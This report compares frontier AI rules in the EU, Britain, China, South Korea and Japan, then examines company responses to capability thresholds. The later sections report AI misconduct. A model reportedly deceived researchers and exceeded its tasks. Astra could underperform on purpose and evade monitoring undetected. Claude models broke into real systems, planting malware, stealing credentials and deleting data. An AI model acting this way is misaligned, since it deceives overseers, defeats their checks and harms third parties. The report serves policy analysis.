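| When does the duty start? | Notification once the developer knows the model will pass the threshold; other duties before and after release | During development and before release | No duty specific to frontier models; voluntary testing, often before release |
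| What triggers it? | Training computation above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | A capability tier that the developer has defined | The company's agreement to a test |
| Who judges whether the condition holds? | The developer first, then the Commission | The developer, with the Commission able to check | AISI gives its view; the company decides |
| Who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive? | The developer, to escape classification; the Commission, to require mitigation | The developer, which must apply a safety margin | In effect the government, which has no frontier law to enforce |
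| What is the consequence? | Testing, mitigation, reporting and security; the Commission can have a model withdrawn | Safeguards, or no release | Advice |

### Do legal tradition and uncertainty avoidance explain the difference?

At first sight, the evidence supports the prediction that countries uneasy with ambiguity write numerical thresholds. France and Germany score much higher than Britain on Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index, and they share a law with an exact numerical threshold, while Britain has none.

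The theory correctly predicts only a small part of the European rules. They use a number only to determine who is covered. The provisions that decide what happens to a dangerous model use words such as "acceptable", "appropriate" and "serious", which the theory predicts for low-scoring countries. Three American states also adopted a computing threshold, although the United States scores lower than France or Germany.

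Jasanoff's account of British government as relying on trusted experts and wide discretion fits better, and AISI closely matches it. The clause now before Parliament would also fit, because it would grant broad powers of inspection. However, the British tradition gives experts authority, and AISI has none. A government that could not decide what to do would have produced much the same arrangement.

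Her contrast between American openness and European trust in institutions also appears in who can read the documents. In California, a developer must publish its framework, so anyone can dispute it. Under the European code, developers send the full framework and model report to the AI Office and publish a summary only where that would help control the risk. This difference is better evidence for her contrast than the choice of threshold, because the companies and the dangers are the same in both places.

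Morag-Levine's theory of legal tradition predicts that European authorities can act on incomplete evidence. Article 93 of the EU AI Act is consistent with this. It lets the Commission request mitigation on a "serious and substantiated concern" and sets no specific standard of proof for restricting a model. No court has yet reviewed a use of these powers, so her claims about judges remain untested for AI. Her theory also explains why British regulators can be powerful despite the common law, but not why Britain has no regulator for frontier AI.

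Ireland is a problem for both theories. It has a common-law system and the same uncertainty avoidance score as Britain, yet the AI Act applies there in full because Ireland is in the EU. If Britain had stayed in the EU, its developers would be notifying the Commission too. EU membership is not entirely separate from culture, since leaving was partly a decision about who should make British rules, but the 2016 referendum was not about how to regulate frontier AI.

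Bargaining power is a more plausible explanation for the contrast than industry or party control. A developer that withdrew from the EU would lose a market of about 450 million people, more than six times as many as in Britain, so the Commission can make demands that a British minister might hesitate to make alone. Industry does not explain the contrast because neither Britain nor the EU is home to many leading developers, so both should have little to lose by restricting foreign models. Party control does not explain it either, since the Labour government that replaced the Conservatives in 2024 promised legislation but has not passed any.

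## Frontier AI rules in China, South Korea and Japan

Since 2023, developers in China have needed official approval before offering a chatbot to the public. Neither the European Union nor any American state requires this. South Korea has had a compute threshold in force since January 2026, but its government has paused most enforcement, and Japan's AI law contains no penalties. All three countries have strong central bureaucracies, so a general habit of official control cannot explain why their rules differ so much.

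### How China's approval system works

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued its Interim Measures on generative AI in 2023, which apply to services open to the public. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026), a provider must register its model and pass a security assessment before release if the model has "public opinion or social mobilization capabilities". A popular chatbot is one example. The rule does not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, even if the model is dangerous.

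To pass, the provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, treats customers fairly, respects individual rights, and is transparent and reliable. A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out two steps for showing this. The provider first prepares documents showing that its training data complied with the rules, that the people labelling the data followed proper procedures, and that it has a plan for monitoring the model after release. It then tests the model for 31 risks, ranging from forbidden content to unreliable service. The standard is officially a recommendation, but companies that need approval have a reason to follow it.

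A provider that fails may not offer the model to the public. The system works much like a licence, and *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) cites earlier research that describes it as one. The developer has to prove its case, and the model stays off the market if officials do nothing, unlike under the EU's AI Act.

However, Chinese developers do not have to prove that a model is safe from catastrophic misuse. Officials could reject the model from the earlier example, which might be able to advise on bioweapons, because of its answers about politics. They could also approve it when no one has tested what it knows about pathogens. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They also cite an Asia Society analysis which found that the government implicitly ranks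 information control first among AI risks.

A February 2024 draft of the Chinese standard went further, telling developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard does not require tests for these dangers. Zhang and colleagues propose that companies should have to pass such tests and adopt a safety framework before they can register a model. This would be a small change to the procedure, but registration, which now checks whether a model's content is acceptable, would become close to precautionary licensing of frontier models.

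Models with published weights are another weak point in China's system. Zhang and colleagues cite a *Science* article, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that lists exemptions for open-source AI among the main features of Chinese regulation. Prior approval would be most useful for these models because nobody can recall published weights, but China's system may treat them the most leniently.

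### Catastrophic risk in Chinese policy

Chinese officials have written a lot about catastrophic AI risk, but almost none of it is binding. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and the country's cyber emergency team published in September 2025, covers loss of human control and the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposes grading risks by how people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent the system is. The framework is guidance and sets no capability level at which a developer must stop.

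The government has also started to treat AI as a possible source of national emergencies. Its emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 define four severity levels for incidents involving generative AI and describe what providers should do before, during and after one. These plans mostly cover what to do once something has started to go wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that if-then commitments would fill this gap, because a company would choose its safeguards before a test showed that it needed them.

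The closest Chinese equivalent of such commitments is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It sets "yellow lines" and "red lines". A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight. A model that crosses a red line, for example by making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread, can face limits on further development or release. The framework measures biological risk partly with question-and-answer tests, which cannot confirm that a model would be useful to an attacker.

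Few Chinese companies have followed this example. Seventeen, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess models before release, and five more signed an updated version in 2025. But none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments has published the safety framework it promised, according to Zhang and colleagues. Five of the other 17 signatories had not published one either. A survey by Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluation.

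China's leaders have endorsed preparing for AI emergencies, but only in general terms. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China should set up systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A later State Council white paper on national security called for "tiered management" of technologies such as AI. Framework 2.0 is more specific about the danger. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis cited by Zhang and colleagues, it amounts to official recognition that during training AI systems inevitably absorb knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

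| Chinese measure | Binding? | Does it address catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Yes | Not directly |
| GB/T 45654-2025, the testing standard | Formally a recommendation | Not directly |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025 | Yes | Only through general language on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | No | Yes |
| Emergency response guidelines, 2025 | No | Partly, through cyberattacks and other severe incidents |
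| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | No | Yes, with red lines |
| Company commitments, 2024 and 2025 | No | In general terms |
| Xi's April 2025 remarks and the State Council white paper | No | Only in general terms |

The non-binding documents could still matter, because Chinese regulators often try out an idea as guidance before making it compulsory. But China has no general AI law yet. Academics wrote one proposal, which AGORA reproduces as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, but the legislature has not adopted it. Zhang and colleagues report that the State Council has repeatedly indicated that officials are drafting AI laws, and suggest that one of these laws could require developers to adopt safety frameworks.

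### South Korea's threshold and its extra conditions

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of its regulatory provisions concern generative AI and "high-impact" uses such as hiring and medical devices. Article 32 covers frontier models.

Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with at least as much computation as the government specifies by decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as in the American state laws and ten times the EU's. According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the decree also requires that the system use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have widespread and significant effects on people's fundamental rights. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), the law professor Sangchul Park reads the last condition as also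 covering human life and physical safety.

The developer of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The ministry's draft rules of September 2025 set deadlines for these reports. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists them as three months after confirmation that a system is covered, one month after a major change or new risk, seven days after a serious incident, and once a year after that. The draft guidelines explain how to calculate training computation from hardware logs as well as from theoretical estimates, which could give officials something to check besides the developer's own figure.

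*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the Act took effect, the government believed no model in the world met all the conditions. But Park cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10²⁶. If those estimates are right, at least two models had already passed the numerical threshold. The government must either have doubted the estimates or decided that the models did not meet the other conditions. In the second case, the threshold had little effect, and two loosely worded conditions determined who was covered.

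The penalties are small. The ministry can order a company to correct or suspend a violation, and can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if it ignores the order. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 20 minutes. The ministry also needs a breach of the Act to issue an order, and the Act does not specify how far a developer must reduce a risk. A developer that had assessed its model, added some safeguards and reported the results could argue that it had complied, even if the model remained dangerous.

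For at least the first year, the ministry will not normally investigate or fine companies, and it may extend this grace period. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, so companies are still legally required to comply. Shin & Kim note that the ministry will make exceptions to the grace period only for serious cases, such as those involving loss of life or human rights violations. During the grace period, this makes a trigger-based rule close to a harm-based one.

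Critics object to the trigger as well as the enforcement. ITIF, an American think tank, criticizes "blunt regulatory triggers" in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). Park argues that the threshold needs rethinking because computation after training now matters as much as computation during training. Both could be right, but removing the numerical threshold would leave only the conditions that are harder to apply.

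A bill from members of the conservative People Power Party would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. It is one of nine bills to amend the Act that 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Its sponsors argue that powerful new models have made such threats real. Officials could then bring a model under control by designating it, whether or not it had used 10²⁶ operations.

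### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan passed its Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology in May 2025. As its title suggests, the Act prioritizes promoting AI development and use. It creates a government headquarters for AI strategy under the prime minister and calls for a national plan. Park describes it as "soft law", which relies on official guidance and cooperation instead of regulation and penalties.

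Companies that develop or use AI in their business have a duty to cooperate with government measures. The government can study how the technology is developing, analyse cases in which improper use has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice based on what it finds. The Act has no compute or capability threshold, requires no tests before release, and gives officials no power to fine a company or stop a model.

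If Japanese officials learned that a company was about to release a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon, they could investigate and advise a delay, but the company could release the model anyway without breaking the Act. Officials might still have some influence through "administrative guidance", a long tradition of informal requests that companies often follow because they expect to need the ministry's goodwill later. That pressure probably works better on a Japanese manufacturer that deals with a ministry every month than on an American developer with a sales office in Tokyo.

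### What translations and published rules leave out

English accounts of these laws can mislead readers about whom the laws bind. Shin & Kim translate one category of regulated company in the Korean Act as "AI deployer". In European law, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a company screening job applicants. But Park explains that the Korean ministry's guidelines treat such a company as a "user", which the Act protects, and regulate the businesses that supply the software. The supplier's main duties are then to the hiring company, and the job applicant gets little direct protection. Much of this comes from the ministry's guidelines and is not apparent from the statute alone.

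Even the Act's name varies in English translation. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) notes that "Basic Act" is more literal, while the preferred translation in official Korean guidance is "Framework Act". This difference is harmless, but the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so translating it as "safety" can make a rule about cyberattacks or political stability sound like one about losing control of AI.

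Unpublished practice is a bigger problem in China. The written rules do not show how often officials refuse a model, what changes they privately ask companies to make, or whether they already ask leading developers about weapons. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results. In March 2026, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had warned state-owned companies and government agencies against using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Chinese cyber authorities had publicly warned that OpenClaw could delete important data or perform unauthorised operations. Officials therefore seem able to restrict AI quickly on a warning of possible harm, without a threshold in any published law. The Interim Measures alone do not show that officials would ignore a model that could help make a weapon.

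The table covers the main binding rule in each country as written.

| | China: Interim Measures | South Korea: AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Japan: 2025 AI promotion law |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the duty start? | Before public release | Once a system meets the conditions, then throughout its life | No fixed point; companies must cooperate with government measures |
| What triggers it? | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | 10²⁶ operations, cutting-edge technology and a likely widespread impact | A government measure or inquiry, sometimes after misuse |
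| Who judges whether the condition holds? | The regulator, after the developer's own tests | The developer first, then the ministry | The government |
| Who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive? | The developer | Unclear for classification; the ministry, to show a violation | In effect the government, which can only advise |
| What is the consequence? | No public release without approval | Risk management and reports; orders and small fines after the grace period | Guidance and advice |

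### Uncertainty avoidance and legal tradition

Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index predicts these rules badly. Japan and South Korea both score high, yet Japan set no threshold. China scores low but has the strictest control over releases. A more defensible version of the theory is that high-scoring countries prefer exact numbers to official judgement. This fits South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but not the two vague conditions that accompany it. It also fails in China, where the testing standard includes detailed numerical requirements despite the country's low score.

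Morag-Levine's theory of legal tradition explains these cases somewhat better. Japan and South Korea modelled much of their modern law on that of continental Europe, and China borrowed from the same sources. Her theory predicts that officials in such countries may act on incomplete evidence. China's approval system clearly fits, and South Korea's Article 32 applies before anyone is hurt. But Japan has a similar legal inheritance and chose to give advice. Japan's choice fits the distinction between permissive and prescriptive precaution, since a tradition of strong administration did not lead it to regulate strictly.

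South Korea's history shows how the choice can depend on politics. Early versions of its bill included the principle "allow first, regulate later", which would have written a harm-based approach into law. Park reports that citizen groups objected and that the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle in 2023, which the Assembly eventually did. Park also describes what a Korean scholar calls a "bashing culture", in which the public and the media blame the government after a shocking accident if there was no punitive law. Officials who fear that blame have a reason to pass a law early but less reason to make it strict, which could explain why South Korea combined an early law with light penalties. This cultural explanation is more specific than a national dislike of ambiguity, but nobody has tested whether officials in Japan face less blame.

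### Information control, industrial strategy and copying

The Communist Party's control of information explains the form of China's rules better than any of the cultural theories. A government worried mainly about public opinion would regulate services that reach the public, test their output, and leave private research alone, as the Interim Measures do. That worry does not explain the newer documents on weapons and loss of control, which suggests that Chinese officials have a second concern but have not yet given it the same legal force.

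Industrial strategy helps explain why all three governments have been cautious about restricting frontier models. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), a national plan from South Korea's presidential AI council, aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the ministry's next changes to the decree aimed to promote the industry, partly by encouraging public bodies to buy AI products. Park found that no Korean developer's model had reached 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold places little burden on them. A lower threshold might have covered some of their models. Japan's law has an even clearer industrial purpose. But Chinese developers compete at the frontier and still have to get approval, so a government can want a strong AI industry and still control releases.

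South Korea copied much of the text of its AI Framework Act from foreign laws and bills. Park traces the Act's overall structure to the EU's AI Act, the term "high-impact AI" to a Canadian bill that never passed, and part of Article 32 to California's vetoed SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* points out that, unlike the EU's Act, the Korean law bans no AI practices, and that its fines are lower.

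Park argues that the ministry copied European law because it wanted to pass a law quickly and extend its authority, and the EU offered a ready-made model that also appealed to citizen groups. The more common explanation for such copying is access to the European market. Park is not neutral, having advised the ministry against the EU approach in 2021 and later worked with the council that wants to amend the Act. It is also easier to verify which provisions the ministry borrowed than why it borrowed them.

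South Korea could also have been a test of Mei and Sag's claim that the EU's AI rules grew out of a particular European history. South Korea doesn't share that history but adopted a similar trigger, which would count against the claim if it had done so independently. But it borrowed from the EU and California, so the similarity is little evidence of what either European or Korean culture would have produced alone.

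Timing may explain part of the difference between South Korea and Japan. South Korea began drafting its law when the EU's approach looked likely to become the international standard, and passed it in December 2024. Japan passed its law five months later, after the United States had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and governments had begun to favour lighter rules. South Korea kept its law but responded to the same shift with narrow guidelines and a long grace period. By early 2026 the two countries were closer in practice than in law, since neither was likely to penalise a frontier developer before someone had been hurt.

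## What has happened when AI companies' thresholds were reached

American state laws and the EU's code of practice leave developers to set most of their own capability thresholds. Governments that rely on these thresholds therefore depend on how companies respond when a test result is positive or inconclusive. Since May 2025, several companies have had to decide how to respond.

### How a company decides

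METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Nine of the frameworks contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

A company usually bases a threshold on a threat model, which is a plausible route from an AI model's abilities to a disaster. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology if it helps novices create a known threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 would. Staff then test the model, typically before release and sometimes during training, and try to draw out its best performance. They may ask it long biology questions and compare its answers with experts' answers, or measure how much it helps novices with a task.

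Managers have to decide whether the results amount to "meaningful help", because no single score determines this. At OpenAI, a model rated "Critical", the level above "High", needs safeguards during development as well as before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the company's leaders can override the group.

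### Two models that developers could not clear in 2025

Anthropic's threshold for extra protection was that a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model had crossed that threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on the key evaluations than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had not needed extra protection, and Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for Opus 4. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that when the risk was unclear, "we want to bias towards caution" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

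Anthropic therefore applied a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Automated classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. The company also pays people who find jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. It lists more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so copying files as large as the weights would take time.

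Anthropic's policy required the stricter safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The policy therefore also required them when testing was inconclusive.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can operate software on a user's behalf. The company treated the agent as "High" for biology while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to Fortune (2025), the agent refuses suspicious requests, and a monitoring system flags others for expert review. OpenAI later treated GPT-5 the same way.

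*ChatGPT Agent*, by ailabwatch, says the agent's test results were much like those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. If so, OpenAI changed the classification mainly because its judgement had changed. *Risky Business*, by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the decision as precautionary. But *ChatGPT Agent* points out that OpenAI did not say whether it had the security controls its framework requires at this level, and calls such a claim "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

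Both companies' decisions were consistent with the earlier cost comparison for cases where missing a dangerous model is far worse than a false alarm. The safeguards were also fairly cheap. Anthropic later described their cost as reasonable, and both companies still released their products. These cases show that leading developers will pay for filters and security even when the evidence of danger is weak, but they provide little evidence about whether a developer would give up a product.

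### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy implied a pause in training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safety procedures. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that promise.

One of Anthropic's three main reasons was that the thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

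Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and said that no company could build some of the safeguards alone. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. The highest is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and RAND calls it "currently not possible".

A collective-action problem lay behind these reasons. If Anthropic paused and its rivals did not, less careful companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose influence over safety. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

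The new version keeps the ASL-3 safeguards whatever competitors do. Protection against theft by states is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

Williams and Freund worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and other companies more likely to weaken their own policies. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report in which the company admits to a high risk and defends the release anyway would attract less attention. They also think that a company that blames a collective-action problem should push harder for regulation.

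They nevertheless came to view the revision more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because a footnote in the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz also appreciated the honesty but complained that Anthropic had replaced hard commitments with "reasonable-to-us arguments".

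Anthropic changed the policy before any model had reached the higher thresholds, so nobody found out whether it would have kept its promise to pause. Its argument about competitors is a good reason for a law that binds every company. Governments should not count on a voluntary pause, because companies are least likely to keep that promise when they are competing most closely.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

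### OpenAI slows one model and shelves another

In August 2026, after a few days of tests on a new model, Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring for dangerous actions whenever the model was used as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

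By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of building attacks from known software flaws. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra also found and used two previously unknown ones. In expert-led tests, it also took control of a computer through a well-protected browser. This is much stronger evidence than either company had about biology in 2025, because testers can safely watch a model carry out a complete cyberattack on their own machines.

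OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards were nonetheless good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed to refuse about one in twelve, but OpenAI had other layers of protection and limited access to the most advanced hacking features. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical and less than four weeks after the first warning.

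OpenAI did slow down, but it set the threshold, interpreted the tests and decided when the safeguards were sufficient. Its models had also broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, which gave it another reason to slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in some training after the break-in and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI accepted the delays and extra computation partly because of the break-in, so the episode does not show that a threshold alone would have been enough.

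Later in September OpenAI went further and cancelled the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. Gangwar writes that the model had been expected to be a major improvement on its predecessor, especially in handling tasks without human help.

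This is the clearest case of a leading company giving up a release, and OpenAI had published no capability threshold for the behaviour. METR lists biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself as the three categories in the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which leaves out deception. In August OpenAI had announced that it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, but it stated no score that outsiders could use to check the September decision. Because the standard is unpublished, OpenAI could apply it more leniently next time.

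### Thresholds that outsiders cannot compare

Even when companies publish thresholds for the same danger, the thresholds describe different things. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' rules on hacking.

| Company and level | What triggers the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
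| OpenAI, Critical | The model builds working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | None |

OpenAI bases its thresholds on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its threshold on how much harm would follow, so the same model could be "High" at OpenAI and below the threshold at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's earlier policy listed cyberattacks as a danger to watch but set no threshold for them, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

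Whether a model reaches a threshold also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Under Meta's framework, the test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that most frameworks compare a new model with existing AI, which can gradually make a dangerous level of ability seem normal. If each model is only slightly more helpful than the last, none may look dangerous. OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this problem by using a fixed 2021 baseline.

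Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm, which they calculate as the number of attempted attacks in a year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 10 percent succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage. The expected harm is $100 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 12 percent, the expected harm rises by $80 million, to $180 million. A regulator could set the same limit on that increase for every company.

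The formula is simple, but the numbers it needs are hard to get. The paper's figures for hacking are mostly illustrative, and it proposes no limit for biology because there was too little evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. For now, a government that wants comparable thresholds would do better to prescribe a particular test and pass mark.

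In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, the broadest recent comparison of company practice, seven outside experts graded nine companies. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The grades are subjective and come from an advocacy group. The three companies that failed overall are American (xAI), Chinese (DeepSeek) and European (Mistral), so a company's home jurisdiction is a poor guide to how carefully it manages risk. Mistral came last even though the EU has some of the strictest rules for frontier AI.

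### Tests that miss, and safeguards that do not exist

Developers long relied on showing that a model failed at dangerous tasks. METR's policy director warned in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) that this was getting harder. METR had designed AI research tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and models already did about as well as people do in their first two hours. Once a model passes every practical test, the developer has to rely on safeguards and monitoring instead.

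A model might also fail a test on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected in experiments that pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra behaved better overall than its predecessor but was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. A capability threshold gives little protection if the model can hide the capability, and a missed danger is the most damaging error in the earlier comparison of rules.

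Some safeguards do not exist yet, and others are too demanding for small companies. Painter describes a worry that a developer with 30 employees might have to halt its research and assign the whole team to security. A law that requires protection against the best state hackers would in practice ban any model it covers, at least until governments help to build that protection. If legislators want such a ban, they should say so openly.

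### The break-ins of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in was one of several incidents in 2026 in which models entered real outside systems during security tests. OpenAI learned of it a week later, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic then searched its records and found four more incidents involving Claude models. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

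In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, it concluded instead that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release tests had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the attacks, and has given METR wide access for an independent investigation. This change within two months is a good argument for outside review, because a regulator relying on the first account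 would have treated the problem mainly as a badly configured test.

These incidents meet a harm-based standard if the law counts intrusion and lost data as harm, but not if it requires deaths or mass damage. None of the companies reported an injury. The incidents are also strong evidence of a wider risk, because they show that models can break into real systems without anyone directing each step. However, testers had switched off the usual safeguards, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The incidents provide no evidence about biological weapons.

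It is unclear whether any government has changed a binding rule because an AI company's threshold was reached. British ministers proposed inspection powers in October, and some members of Congress called for new rules, but neither effort had produced a law by early December.

The strongest known American action came before the companies disclosed the break-ins. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department used export-control powers and cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. Officials acted without a frontier AI law or a published capability threshold, so a company can face a halt even if it has followed its own framework. This fits Morag-Levine's view that American demands for proof do not extend to defence.

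### What voluntary decisions reveal about legal ones

The 2025 decisions were voluntary. By 2026 California could fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its published framework, but that is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a leading model. None of the companies attributed its decision to the threat of a fine. Their conduct is therefore not evidence of how they would respond to a penalty large enough to matter.

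A large penalty could make companies take a positive test more seriously. It could also make them write vaguer thresholds or test less thoroughly, since the duty applies only if a company finds the capability. Anthropic's old policy created a similar incentive without any fine. Independent testers with a legal right of access would reduce this problem, because the company would no longer control whether its models were tested.

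The public record also probably makes AI companies look more careful than they are, because it comes mainly from two companies that publish a lot about their models, and a company that crossed a threshold without disclosing it would not appear. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model. Governments have reasonable evidence that some leading developers will add safeguards when a test is inconclusive. Only OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a developer will give up a planned release, and OpenAI made that decision under a standard it had not published.
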